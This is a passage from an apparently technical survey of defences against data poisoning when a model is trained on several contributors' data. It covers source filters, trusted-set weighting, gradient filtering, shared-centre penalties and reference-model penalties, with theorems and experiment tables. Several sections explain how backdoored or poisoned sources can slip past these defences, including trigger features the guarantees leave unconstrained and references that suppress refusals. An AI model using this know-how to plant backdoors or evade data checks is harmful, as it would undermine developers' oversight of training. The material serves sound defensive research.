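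The threshold depends on s(m), which bounds the gap between the average error on m honest examples and the true error, for all candidate models at once. This bound usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The average error on each honest source is within s(m) of the true error, so the averages on any two honest sources differ by at most 2s(m), which is the threshold. As long as most sources are honest, all the honest ones pass.

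A poisoned source can pass as well, but only if it is close to at least one honest source, because there are too few poisoned sources to make up half the total. The errors it assigns to models are then within 3s(m) of the true ones: up to 2s(m) from the honest source, and up to s(m) more from there to the truth. Poisoned sources make up at most a share α of what the filter keeps, so together they distort the average by at most 3α·s(m). The k honest sources add their own sampling error, s(km). This distortion can flatter the model that training selects and also count against the best model, so it enters twice. The selected model's error exceeds that of the best available model by at most

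2s(km) + 6α·s(m),

or roughly 1/√(km) + α/√m, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The 1/√(km) term is the usual error of learning from all the honest data, and α/√m is the error added by the attack. Both go to zero as each source grows, which can't happen if the learner merges the sources first. The algorithm doesn't need α as an input, and if every source is honest, it learns at the normal rate for Nm examples. In the ten-contributor case, the two terms are 0.011 and 0.006, while an honest contributor training alone on 1,000 examples gets 0.032. By this measure, honest contributors gain from sharing data even when two of the ten are malicious.

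The constants weaken this considerably. Suppose the learner chooses from only 1,000 candidate models and wants the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence. A standard inequality then gives s(1,000) = 0.082, and the bound on the excess error is 15%. It rises only to 16% if the attacker can inspect all the data before choosing which two sources to replace. But each contributor would have to supply about 24,000 examples to bring the 15% bound below 3.1%, the error that merging cannot avoid.

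The same calculation is hopeless for language models. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has so many possible settings that s(m) falls below 1 only with about 44 billion examples per source. Counting settings is a crude measure of a model's flexibility, and better ones exist. Still, in *FLEA*, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) call the 2020 filter mostly of theoretical interest because it needs impractically large training sets.

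A generous threshold can also let backdoored sources pass. With 1,000 candidate models and 1,000 examples per source, the threshold is 0.165. A model that ignores the trigger does well on honest sources but fails on backdoored examples, so the discrepancy between an honest source and one with 10% backdoored examples is around 0.1, and the backdoored source would probably pass. Two such sources would add 200 backdoored examples to the training set, and *The 'Sure' Trap* found that about 50 were enough for a compliance backdoor.

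The theorem would still hold in that case. It limits the average error on honest data. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, the model's answers to triggered inputs don't affect that average, so a guarantee for the filter doesn't rule out backdoors.

### Why more sources cannot replace more examples per source

A third theorem applies to every learner, including those that keep the sources apart. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls a share α of the sources can force an error above α/(8m) with probability above 1/20. This bound does not depend on the number of sources, N.

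The attack again uses a rare input, this time one with probability α/(2m), which is one in 10,000 when α = 0.2 and m = 1,000. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sources are malicious. The 800 honest sources contain about 80 copies of the rare input, nearly all in different sources. For each honest source that has one, the attacker makes a duplicate that differs only in the label of the rare input. The 200 malicious sources are enough to hold all these duplicates, and the attacker fills the remaining ones with common inputs. Every source that contains the rare input now has a duplicate with the opposite label, so knowing who supplied which data doesn't help in choosing between them.

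With 10,000 contributors, the honest copies and the attacker's sources would both increase tenfold, so the learner would be no better off. Larger sources help because the input then appears in too many honest sources for the attacker to duplicate them all.

A learner that picks the wrong label here is wrong on only one input in 10,000, and the theorem's general limit is lower, at one in 40,000. Such an error matters mainly for inputs that only a minority of contributors encounter, such as an unusual but dangerous request. An attacker can contradict all the honest evidence about these inputs without much effect on average error.

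There is a large gap between this lower limit, which shrinks like α/m, and the filter's guarantee, which shrinks like α/√m. The guarantee also worsens as the set of candidate models becomes more flexible. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, removed that second problem from the attack term. For yes-or-no classification with α up to 0.4, they prove an excess error of order

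α √(ln(1/α)/m),

provided there are enough sources.

The filter evaluates all the sources together. Between honest sources, the share of examples that falls in any given region of the data varies by a predictable amount. If a group of poisoned sources shifts the average share, it also increases the variation, and the filter removes sources until the variation is back to normal. A group of poisoned sources can stand out this way even if each one looks acceptable in every pairwise comparison.

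The number of sources this requires grows with V/α², where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate models can label in every possible way. With V = 100 and α = 0.2 this is 2,500 sources, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, so the result doesn't help a developer with ten contributors. The general algorithm is also too slow to run. Jain and Orlitsky give an efficient version only for models that classify points on a line by the intervals they fall in.

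In *FLEA*, Iofinova and colleagues make the filter more practical in a different way, by replacing the theoretical threshold with one taken from the data. For each source, the algorithm computes a chosen quantile of its distances to the other sources, such as the distance that 60% of them fall within. It then keeps the sources with the lowest values, using a quantile of these values as the cut-off. This works with much less data, but it discards roughly a fixed share of the sources even when all of them are honest. Iofinova and colleagues also add two measures to the discrepancy so that the filter detects sources that would make a classifier unfair to a group of people. They prove that, given enough data, the filter protects both accuracy and fairness if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt.

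All these guarantees are easiest to obtain when honest sources resemble one another. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao for sources whose inputs come from different distributions but whose correct labels follow a common rule. In that setting, a learner can still find a good separate model for each honest source, but no method can reliably find one good model for all of them.

Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, allow honest sources to differ and estimate both a common model and one for each source. They prove that filters which rank sources by a score, including the 2020 filter, can have an error that grows with the number of parameters. Their own method instead filters the sources' gradients, the directions in which each source would move the model, at every step of training. It avoids most of this extra error,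 but the proof requires the loss to be bowl-shaped near the best model, which is not generally true of neural networks.

### What the theorems imply for penalised pooling

The merging theorem extends to a learner penalised for moving away from a fixed reference model, though this is an inference, since Konstantinov and colleagues don't discuss such penalties. If a developer chooses the reference and the penalty strength without regard to the sources, the fitted model depends only on the merged data. The theorem therefore applies, and some task and attack will make the learner fail.

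In the two-input example, the pool supports both labels for the rare input equally, so the penalty makes the learner choose the reference's answer. The learner's error is zero if that answer is right and 12.5% if it is wrong.

The attacker can also spend all 2,000 poisoned examples on the rare input, so that wrong labels outnumber right ones by two to one. Suppose the developer uses KL(reference‖model), which has the same effect as adding λ answers from the reference for every answer in the training set. If the reference almost always gives the right label, the fitted probability of the wrong one is

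(2/3) / (1 + λ),

which drops below one half once λ exceeds 1/3. If the reference almost always gives the wrong label, the probability is (2/3 + λ)/(1 + λ), and a stronger penalty makes it worse.

The protection therefore depends on whether the reference already fits the true distribution. A good pretrained model will fit it in many respects, and the penalty may work well there. But developers fine-tune a model because it lacks some knowledge or skill, and on those points the reference can't reliably break the tie.

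A reference model trained on trusted data supplies information that the theorem's learner lacks. A trusted set of 100 examples would contain the 12.5% input about 12 times, with the right label. It would help much less with the one-in-10,000 input, which it would include only about 1% of the time.

The merging theorem also doesn't apply when the learner uses references trained on single sources, because training them requires knowing who supplied each example. In the two-input example, eight references would give the right label and two the wrong one. The theorem no longer rules out success, but success isn't guaranteed, and how much protection the references give depends on how the learner combines them. The lower bound on examples per source still applies, because it covers every way of using the same sources.

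### Weighting sources by comparison with trusted data

Instead of training a reference model on the trusted examples, a developer can use them to decide how much each source should count. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure the discrepancy dᵢ between each source and a small trusted set. They then choose weights wᵢ, which are non-negative and sum to one, to minimise

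Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ + c √(Σᵢ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of examples in source i. Finally, they train one model on the weighted data. The sum on the left is small when sources that resemble the trusted set get most of the weight. The square root is small when the weight is spread over many examples, which reduces sampling error. The constant c sets the balance, and they choose it by cross-validation on the trusted set, which avoids tuning on poisoned data.

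The formula comes from a proven bound on the final model's error under the trusted distribution. The bound has a term for each part of the formula and another for the flexibility of the candidate models. The formula omits this last term because it hardly depends on the weights.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Eight honest sources have a discrepancy of 0.05 from the trusted set, and two poisoned ones have a discrepancy of 0.4. Each of the ten has 1,000 examples. The trusted set has 100 examples and counts as an eleventh source with a discrepancy of zero. Weighting the ten contributors equally gives 0.12 + 0.010c, using only the eight honest ones gives 0.05 + 0.011c, and using only the trusted set gives 0.1c. Of these three choices, using the eight honest sources is best when c is between about 0.6 and 59. Using only the trusted set is best when c is smaller, and weighting all ten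 contributors equally is best when c is larger.

This method doesn't need an honest majority, because it uses the trusted set to decide which sources are good. However, the theorem assumes a weaker attacker than the 2020 paper does. The attacker can choose a poisoned source's distribution, but the examples are drawn from it at random, so the attacker can't choose them individually.

When labels are yes-or-no, the developer can find the discrepancy between two datasets by flipping all the labels in one, merging the two, and training a classifier on the mixture. A classifier that does well on the mixture is accurate on one original dataset and inaccurate on the other, and the discrepancy is the largest such gap in accuracy that a model can have. The exact discrepancy is hard to compute, so Konstantinov and Lampert approximate it.

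In one experiment, they classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They targeted one of 957 products at a time, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. There was no attacker, but the other products varied in how relevant they were to the target. Their method had an average error of 28.9%, a modest improvement over training on the trusted reviews alone (30.1%) or on all the reviews merged (31.2%). Training a separate model on each product and taking medians of the results did worse than merging, with errors between 32.5% and 32.9%.

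A second experiment did corrupt the data. It divided photographs of animals into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the trusted set, and corrupted up to all 59 others. The six types of corruption included shuffling the labels, blurring the images and giving every image the same label. It trained linear classifiers to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether the animal was black, which gave 510 combinations of attribute and corruption.

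With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, weighting was clearly better than merging in 468 combinations, clearly better than using the trusted set alone in 442, and clearly worse in none. "Clearly" means that the averages over 100 runs differed by more than their standard deviations combined. With all 59 corrupted, weighting did about as well as the trusted set alone, the best one could hope for. Methods based on medians worked reasonably well until about half the sources were corrupted, then failed.

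These corruptions were crude and not designed to get past the weighting. A source with a few backdoored examples would have a small discrepancy from the trusted set and keep most of its weight. The experiments are good evidence that a small trusted set can protect against broken or irrelevant sources, but they provide little evidence about careful attackers.

### Contamination attacks in multi-party training

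*Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) studies an attacker who wants the pooled model to look useful. A few organisations, such as banks or hospitals, send data to a central server, which trains one model on all of it. The server gives an organisation the joint model only if it beats a model trained on that organisation's data alone. This discourages organisations from sending junk, but a malicious one can still add a false association between an attribute and a label. For example, a bank could teach the joint model to reject applicants from one group, then pick up the customers its competitors turn away.

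They divided each of three datasets among ten parties and contaminated 5% of the records, equal to half of one party's data. They then measured how often the model gave the attacker's chosen label to records with the chosen attribute.

| Dataset and false association | Clean training data | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Census records: a racial group and low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit cards: single men and missed payments | 11% | 23% |
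| News posts: the word "Computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News posts: the word "BMW" and baseball | 0% | 38% |

The joint model was still more accurate overall than a model trained by one party alone, so the server would have released it. Checking the accuracy for each label, comparing the parties' data statistically and retraining without each party in turn all proved unreliable or too computationally demanding as general defences.

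Their own defence also adds a penalty to pooled training, but this penalty uses information about which party supplied each record. A second model is trained to predict the party from the main model's output, and the main model is trained to predict the right label while making the party as hard as possible to predict. If the main model learned an association found in only one party's data, its output would help identify that party, so the penalty discourages learning it. The developer doesn't need to know which party is malicious or which attribute it has targeted.

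Hayes and Ohrimenko prove that if the main model's outputs are statistically independent of the party, and the party's identity fully determines the contamination, then the outputs are also independent of the contamination. They acknowledge that training may never reach this ideal independence. When honest parties have different kinds of customers, the correct answers can depend on the party, and a model whose outputs are independent of the party must then lose some accuracy.

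In the experiments, the defence greatly reduced the false associations and kept the joint model more accurate than one party's own model. It helped even when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties, although the total number of contaminated records was the same however many parties the attacker controlled.

They also divided the census records by occupation, so that nine honest parties had different kinds of data. The defence lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 70.9%. They then trained a new model to identify the party from the main model's outputs. It was right 19.3% of the time with the defence and 64.2% without it, while guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The test included no contamination, so it shows that the defence reduces accuracy only slightly when parties differ, but not that it still protects against contamination in that case.

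### Keeping sources apart when fine-tuning language models

None of these theorems gives a useful guarantee for a modern language model, but the idea of comparing sources still applies. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each source. They use agreement between these copies to write new answers to all the training prompts, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on those answers. Their main assumption is that more sources teach the wanted skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. They also point out that penalising divergence from all the per-source models doesn't by itself require agreement, because it averages the models, which keeps part of a change that only one source introduced.

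In one test, four sources contained the same examples of a useful task, classifying the purpose of users' requests. One to three of the sources also contained bad medical advice, and the rest contained good medical advice. The final model classified 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, up from 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of its answers to medical questions. Ordinary training on the merged sources also taught the task, but the resulting model gave bad advice more often, and the rate rose with the number of bad sources.

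The method worked even with three bad sources out of four. It could do without an honest majority because this version kept a change only if all four copies had moved in the same direction, and otherwise fell back on the base model. It therefore relied on the base model being safe, much as a penalty relies on its reference model being safe. When Narang and colleagues required only three of the four copies to agree, there was 1 bad answer out of 80 with one bad source, 13 with two, and 36 with three.

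The test was also easier than a real attack. The bad sources held identical data, and their models differed only in the training seed. Narang and colleagues did not test attackers who know the agreement rule and design their data around it. They also warn that one attacker could pose as several contributors and so create the agreement the method relies on. The theorems have the same weakness, since a bound that depends on the share of corrupt sources is only useful if an attacker can't easily create more of them.

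## What can be proved about pulling source models toward a shared centre

When a developer fits one model to pooled data, poisoned examples affect the same parameters as honest ones. A variant of penalised training gives each source its own parameters and adds a penalty that pulls the source models towards a shared centre. Training finds the centre and the source models together, and the developer can use the centre as the common model. The centre replaces the reference, but nobody has to supply it or vouch for it in advance. The learner also keeps track of which source supplied each example, so the proof that merging the sources can fail does not apply.

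### Limiting how hard each source can pull

Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, minimise

Σᵢ [fᵢ(θᵢ) + λ‖θᵢ − c‖]

over the centre c and the source models θ₁ to θ_N, where fᵢ is the average loss on the m examples from source i. At λ = 0, each source trains alone. When λ is large enough, every source model equals the centre and the method is the same as pooling. The distance in the penalty is not squared, and the protection depends on this.

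Take three sources with means 0, 0 and M again. Let the loss on source i be half the squared distance from its mean xᵢ, and set λ = 1. For any given centre, the best source models are easy to find. If xᵢ lies within λ of the centre, the best model is the centre itself, because moving away from it would add more to the penalty than it took off the loss. Otherwise, the best model lies between the two, at a distance λ from xᵢ. Putting these models back into the objective leaves a function of the centre alone, in which source i contributes

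½(xᵢ − c)² if |xᵢ − c| ≤ λ, and λ|xᵢ − c| − λ²/2 otherwise.

This is the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics. It grows like the squared error for small errors and like the absolute error for large ones. Its slope never exceeds λ, so no source can pull on the centre with a force greater than λ, however extreme its data.

In the example, the two honest sources pull the centre back towards 0 with a combined force of 2c, and a distant poisoned source pulls it away with a force of 1. The forces balance at c = 0.5 for every M above 1.5, whereas the plain average, M/3, grows with M. Duan and Wang show that with a squared penalty, the centre is the plain average for every λ.

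An absolute penalty gave much less protection when a single model was trained on the pooled data with a fixed reference, because the poisoned data still affected that model directly through the squared loss. With a shared centre, the poisoned source has its own model to fit its data, and it affects the centre only through the penalty.

If the honest means are all 0 and a share α of the sources is far away in the same direction, the centre settles at αλ/(1 − α), which is λ/4 when two sources in ten are poisoned. A poisoned source closer to the honest ones can still move the centre as much as it moves the plain average. At M = 1.2, both are 0.4. The method protects the centre and the honest contributors' models but does not repair the poisoned source's own model, which stays at M − 1 for large M.

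### The guarantee for models with many parameters

Duan and Wang extend the result to models with d parameters. Suppose the best parameters for each honest source lie within a distance δ of some common point. They prove that, with a suitable λ, the distance between each honest source's fitted and best parameters is at most a constant times

σ√(d/(Nm)) + min(δ, λ) + αλ,

where σ is the noise level in the individual examples' gradients.

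The first term is the usual error of learning from all Nm examples. The second is the error caused by differences between honest sources. It stops growing at λ because the penalty can move a source's model only a limited distance from what that source would have learned alone. The third comes from the attack. The bound holds even if the attacker rewrites the poisoned datasets completely, as long as α is below some constant.

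For honest models to merge with the centre, λ has to exceed the random differences between honest sources, which are of order σ√(d/m). Duan and Wang therefore set λ to a multiple of √(d/m), apart from a logarithmic term. This requires an estimate of the noise but not of α or δ. If all the sources are honest and similar enough, the result is very likely to be exactly the pooled model, so the protection loses no accuracy compared with pooling.

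With this λ, the attack term is α√(d/m). Duan and Wang prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a smaller attack term when error is measured as the average squared error over all N sources. Tian and colleagues object that this average includes the poisoned sources, whose models nobody needs. They return to an earlier version of Duan and Wang's paper, which measured error on the honest sources alone and gave a lower bound of only α/√m on the attack term, smaller by a factor of √d.

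### Why distance penalties lose a factor of √d

Tian and colleagues show that this gap comes from the method itself rather than from a loose proof. They study a simple case in which every honest example is the same d-dimensional vector plus independent noise with variance 1 in each coordinate, and the learner has to estimate the vector. For a broad family of penalties on the distance from a shared centre, they prove that some attack moves the centre by at least a constant times α√(d/m), with probability at least 3/16. The family includes absolute distance, squared distance and several penalties that level off for distant models. With probability at least 1/16, at least one honest source's own model also has an error of this order.

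With α = 0.1, d = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, this error is 0.01, ignoring constants. The lower limit on any method's error, α/√m, is 0.0001.

The gap comes from the directions of the errors. In this example, the mean of an honest source differs from the true vector by about 0.001 in each of 10,000 coordinates, which puts it about 0.1 from the truth. The honest means lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the truth, so their errors largely cancel when averaged. The attacker can put every poisoned source at a single point that is also 0.1 from the truth. Each one is then at an ordinary distance, but their errors all point the same way. With a tenth of the sources poisoned, this shifts the average by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

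Changing λ doesn't help. If λ is well above 0.1, the attacker can move its sources further out until each pulls with a force of λ, and the centre shifts by αλ/(1 − α), which is more than 0.01. If λ is well below 0.1, each poisoned source pulls with a smaller force, but the honest sources hold the centre in place less firmly too. They also pull with a force of λ, in scattered directions. When the centre moves a small distance s, those directions tilt slightly, and each honest source supplies a restoring force of only about λs/0.1. Balancing the two sides gives

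(1 − α)λs/0.1 = αλ, so s = 0.1α/(1 − α) ≈ 0.011,

and λ has cancelled. This is a simplified version of the argument in the proof.

As λ approaches zero, the centre becomes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the source means. Tian and colleagues conclude that the geometric median and the median taken separately for each parameter both have the same weakness. They prove an error of the same order for filters that rank sources by a score.

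Some other penalties have no shared centre. They penalise the size of all the source models' parameters together, or split each model into two parts and penalise each part differently. Tian and colleagues prove that, even without an attack, these penalties give an error of order √(d/m) in the worst-estimated source, provided enough of the true parameters are not close to zero. Apart from constants, this is no better than training on one source alone.

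The √d factor matters only when there are many sources. The detailed version of the shared-centre theorem assumes at least 96d/α² sources, or 96 million in the example. With fewer than about 1/α² sources, the ordinary error from limited data, √(d/(Nm)), is larger than the attack term. At α = 0.2 that threshold is 25, so a developer with ten contributors would gain little from a better method. In the example, a developer would need about a million sources to gain the full factor of 100.

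### Filtering the gradients

Poisoned sources that look ordinary one at a time can still stand out together along the direction they share, as with Jain and Orlitsky's filter. In the example, the honest means have a standard deviation of about 0.001 along that direction, while the poisoned ones are 0.1 away, or a hundred standard deviations. To avoid standing out, the attacker must keep its sources within a few standard deviations in every direction, which limits the shift to roughly α × 0.001 = 0.0001.

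Tian and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. At every step, the learner computes one gradient per source and finds the direction in which the gradients' variation most exceeds what sampling noise alone should cause. If the excess is above a threshold, the learner takes the share α of sources furthest out in that direction and removes one at random, with more distant sources more likely to be chosen. It repeats this until no direction has an excess above the threshold, then averages the remaining gradients to update the common model.

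The learner estimates the expected variation from the m examples in each source. It measures how much gradients vary within the source and calculates how noisy their average should be. A poisoned source could report a false estimate, so the learner uses only estimates that are close to those of at least a quarter of the sources.

The method can also produce a model for each source. It takes the difference between a source's gradient and the filtered average and shortens it by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. A source's model then departs from the common model only when the source's data differ enough.

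When each source has at least roughly as many examples as the model has parameters, the error of the common model is at most of order

√(d/(Nm)) + α/√m + h√α,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here h is the root-mean-square difference between the sources' true gradients, before any poisoning, and their average. Tian and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order.

The last term arises because honest sources differ. A share α of the sources could each differ from the average by h/√α without pushing the root-mean-square difference above h. If the attacker replaces those sources, the learner loses their contribution to the average, which is α × h/√α = h√α. With α = 0.1 and h = 0.03, this is about 0.0095, so no method could bring the worst-case error much below the 0.01 that the distance penalties already allow.

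The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, that the algorithm starts near the best parameters, and that gradients are rarely extreme. The developer also has to estimate the poisoned share, α, because the algorithm takes it as an input. Duan and Wang's method does not require this estimate.

### Simulations and phone-sensor data

Tian and colleagues compared the methods on simulated linear regression with 40 sources, 50 examples per source and 50 parameters. The honest sources' parameter vectors were scattered around a common vector of length 3. The poisoned sources had shifted inputs and noise, and their outputs were generated using the common vector multiplied by −3. The table gives the distance between the fitted and true common vectors, averaged over 100 runs.

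| Method | No poison | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.20 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.32 | 11.05 | 11.56 | 13.07 | 13.11 |
| Squared penalty | 0.30 | 1.25 | 1.97 | 3.19 | 3.67 |
| Unsquared penalty | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Median of each gradient coordinate | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| Gradient filtering | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The unsquared penalty protected the centre far better than the squared one, as the theory predicts, but filtering did better than both. At α = 0.2, the unsquared penalty's error was 1.9 to 3.3 times that of filtering, depending on how much the honest sources differed. For the honest sources' own models, the unsquared penalty and filtering did equally well when 10% of the sources were poisoned, with average errors of 0.98 and 0.99. At 25%, the unsquared penalty's error rose to 1.48, while filtering's stayed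 at 0.99. Training each source alone gave an error of 1.90.

These simulations don't test the √d theorem, which would require at least 120,000 sources for this number of parameters at α = 0.2. The attack was also crude, because it wasn't designed to stay within the normal spread of the honest gradients. An attacker who knew about the filter would try to do that.

For a test on real data, Tian and colleagues used sensor readings from 30 volunteers who wore a smartphone during six activities. They treated each volunteer as a source and used logistic regression on 100 features to distinguish sitting from the other activities. In the poisoned sources, they flipped the labels and distorted the features. With a fifth of the data used for training, the error rates on honest volunteers were as follows.

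| Method | No poison | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.20 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 3.7% | 4.8% | 7.9% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| A separate model for each source | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Squared penalty | 1.9% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Unsquared penalty | 3.1% | 7.0% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Gradient filtering | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Filtering lost little accuracy, but the unsquared penalty did worse than plain pooling at every poisoned share. Its error was 17%, about what a classifier would get if it never predicted "sitting", one of the six activities. This is surprising because Duan and Wang prove that each source's model stays close to the one trained on that source alone. But their proof requires λ to be small relative to the curvature of the loss. Tian and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which may have selected too large a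 value, especially if the held-out data included poisoned sources.

The squared penalty did best when there was no poison. With 60% of the data used for training, its error was 0.8%, compared with 1.3% for filtering. Once a tenth of the sources were poisoned, it was no better than training each source separately.

### When the reference is the previous model

Sources may also arrive one at a time. A developer who receives a new dataset every month might update the current model on it, with a penalty for moving away from the previous month's model. This form of continual learning is closer to penalised pooling than the shared centre is, because there is only one model and each update has a fixed reference. But if poisoned data changes the model during one update, that change becomes part of the reference for the next.

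In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study this case with a squared-distance penalty whose strength can differ between directions in parameter space. They assume that all honest sources follow the same distribution, and ask whether the model's error goes to zero as the number of sources N grows.

| Sources poisoned | Change to the data | Does the error go to zero? |
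|---|---|---|
| A constant share | A consistent shift, even a small one | Not guaranteed |
| A constant share | Zero-mean noise with variance growing at least as fast as N | Not guaranteed |
| A fixed number | Any change, however large | Yes, with an added check on updates |
| A constant share | Zero-mean noise with variance growing more slowly than N | Yes |

The impossibility proof for consistent shifts uses a model with one parameter. Each update makes the new model a weighted average of the old model and the value in the new source. If the attacker shifts every source by Δ, the expected final error is

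P·e₀ + (1 − P)Δ,

where e₀ is the starting error and P is the product of the weights on the old model at each update. If the penalty is so strong that P stays near 1, the model hardly learns anything. If it is weak enough for P to approach zero, the model learns the shift in full.

This proof assumes that every source is poisoned (α = 1), which leaves no honest data to learn from, so by itself it shows little about a share such as 0.2. But the same weighted average gives a lower bound for smaller shares if the developer fixes the penalty strengths in advance. Once the starting error has faded, an attacker who poisons the sources with the most weight shifts the model by at least αΔ, however many sources arrive.

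For a fixed number of poisoned sources, the penalty alone is not enough. Rejecting every source that causes an unusually large update could also reject an honest source that is correcting earlier damage. Hu and Duan instead combine the last two updates into a score that cancels the influence of the model before them, so it reflects only the two newest sources. If the score is too high, the developer discards both updates and returns to the earlier model.

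With k poisoned sources out of N, the final squared error is of order k²/N. Ignoring constants, ten poisoned sources give an error of 0.1 when N is 1,000 and 0.01 when N is 10,000. If a constant share α of the sources is poisoned, k²/N equals α²N, which grows with N, so the bound no longer guarantees a small error. The proof covers linear regression in which the attacker changes only the labels, and the detection threshold uses the variance of the noise in the honest data.

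Zero-mean noise of limited size is easier to withstand because it averages out over many sources. An attacker can still slow learning by concentrating the noise in the directions where the model is most sensitive. Hu and Duan counter this with a stronger penalty in those directions, and prove that it speeds up learning in a special case where the sources have a stable structure. This guarantee does not cover backdoors, because they change the answers consistently and so do not average out.

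In tests on two sets of small photographs, each divided into 100 sources with 10 chosen at random and poisoned, the check on updates detected every attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the check stayed close to that of a model trained without an attack, while a model with only a Fisher-weighted penalty learned more slowly. Accuracy alone gave no clear sign that an attack had happened. A method that retrained on stored examples from earlier sources resisted these occasional attacks better than the penalty alone, but did worse when the attacker added noise frequently. The experiments measured general accuracy and did not include backdoors.

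### What does not carry over to large neural networks

Duan and Wang assume a convex loss, which has no separate local minima. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so their parameters are far apart and averaging them may produce a useless network. Fine-tuning every source model from the same starting point probably reduces this problem, but the theorems don't cover it. The theorems fit better when a developer freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer, as Hu and Duan did for CIFAR-100. They leave large networks to future work.

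The theorems also require a lot of data and a good estimate of the noise. Duan and Wang require more examples per source than the model has parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, each contributor would have to supply more than 8 billion examples. The right λ depends on the noise in the gradients, which changes as a network trains. The filter of Tian and colleagues requires a measure of how this noise varies in every direction, and a full table of these values for 8 billion parameters would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

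Even where the theorems hold, they bound the distance between parameters, which is a poor guide to behaviour. This matters for a shared centre when one source contains a backdoor. Suppose a linear model has an input feature that equals 1 when the backdoor's trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Honest data never contain the trigger, so the coefficient on this feature doesn't affect any honest source's loss. The honest source models can therefore match the centre's coefficient, whatever it is, without increasing their loss or the penalty. If the poisoned source's loss is lowest when the coefficient is 10, the whole objective is also lowest when the centre's coefficient is 10. This is true even if only one source in a thousand is poisoned, and changing λ makes no difference.

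This does not contradict the theorems of Duan and Wang or of Tian and colleagues, because both assume that every honest source's loss curves upwards in every direction, and here it is flat in the trigger's direction. A fixed reference model with a coefficient of 0 would at least pull the coefficient back towards 0.

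## Using several reference models when some may be poisoned

A fixed reference would limit the trigger coefficient, which a shared centre leaves unconstrained, provided the reference is clean. A developer who trusts none of the ten contributors can train one reference model on each contributor's data, then penalise the pooled model for moving away from all ten. Two of these references are then poisoned, and the damage they do depends on how the penalty combines all ten references.

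### What the sum of several penalties pulls towards

Take N references, π₁ to π_N, with equal weights, and consider a single prompt. With the trained model π first, the average divergence is

(1/N) Σᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ) = Σ_y π(y) [ln π(y) − (1/N) Σᵢ ln πᵢ(y)].

Averaging logarithms gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, g(y) = [π₁(y) × … × π_N(y)]^(1/N). These values usually add up to less than one, so let F be their sum and G(y) = g(y)/F the normalised geometric mean. The average divergence is then

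KL(π‖G) − ln F.

Since F doesn't depend on π, the ten penalties have the same effect as one penalty with G as the reference.

If the penalty is the average of KL(reference‖π) over the references, the only part that depends on π is −Σ_y A(y) ln π(y), where A(y) is the arithmetic mean of the references' probabilities. This equals KL(A‖π) plus a constant, so the penalty pulls the model towards A.

Suppose three reference models assign probabilities of 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.9 to a bad output, and otherwise give a normal answer. The arithmetic mean is 0.3. The geometric mean is about 0.0001 before normalisation and 0.0002 after it. The median is 0.000001, the same probability an honest reference assigns.

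The geometric mean looks fairly safe here only because the poisoned reference still gives the normal answer 10% of the time. With two possible outputs, the log-odds of the bad one under G are the average of its log-odds under the references. The honest references each have log-odds of −13.8. If the poisoned reference gives the normal answer only one time in a trillion, its log-odds are +27.6, the average is zero, and the bad output's probability under G is 50%. At one time in 10¹⁸, that probability is 99%. One extreme value can move this average any distance, just as it could move the mean of the data in the earlier examples.

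| Combination of the three references | Bad output if the poisoned reference gives it 0.9 | Bad output if the poisoned reference gives the normal answer one time in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean, normalised | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| Median, normalised | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The attack on the geometric mean works by suppressing the good answer. If any one reference gives an output zero probability, G does too, however likely the output is under the others. A poisoned reference could therefore rule out correct refusals. An honest reference could do similar damage by accident, for example if its contributor collected no refund disputes and it gives good answers about them a very low probability. The developer can limit this effect by capping each reference's log-odds. With a cap of 13.8 in either direction, the bad output in the example reaches at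 most 1%, which is still 10,000 times its rate under the honest references.

### Pooled training with one reference per source

With the references first, the penalty has the same effect as adding λ answers drawn from A for every answer in the training set. If all ten sources contain the same prompts and each reference reproduces its own source perfectly, A is identical to the pooled data and the penalty has no effect at any strength.

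It does help on prompts that only the poisoned sources contain, such as those with a trigger. There the pooled data always give the bad answer, but the eight honest references give the normal one. If the two poisoned references always give the bad answer, its probability under A is 0.2, and its fitted probability is

p = (1 + 0.2λ)/(1 + λ).

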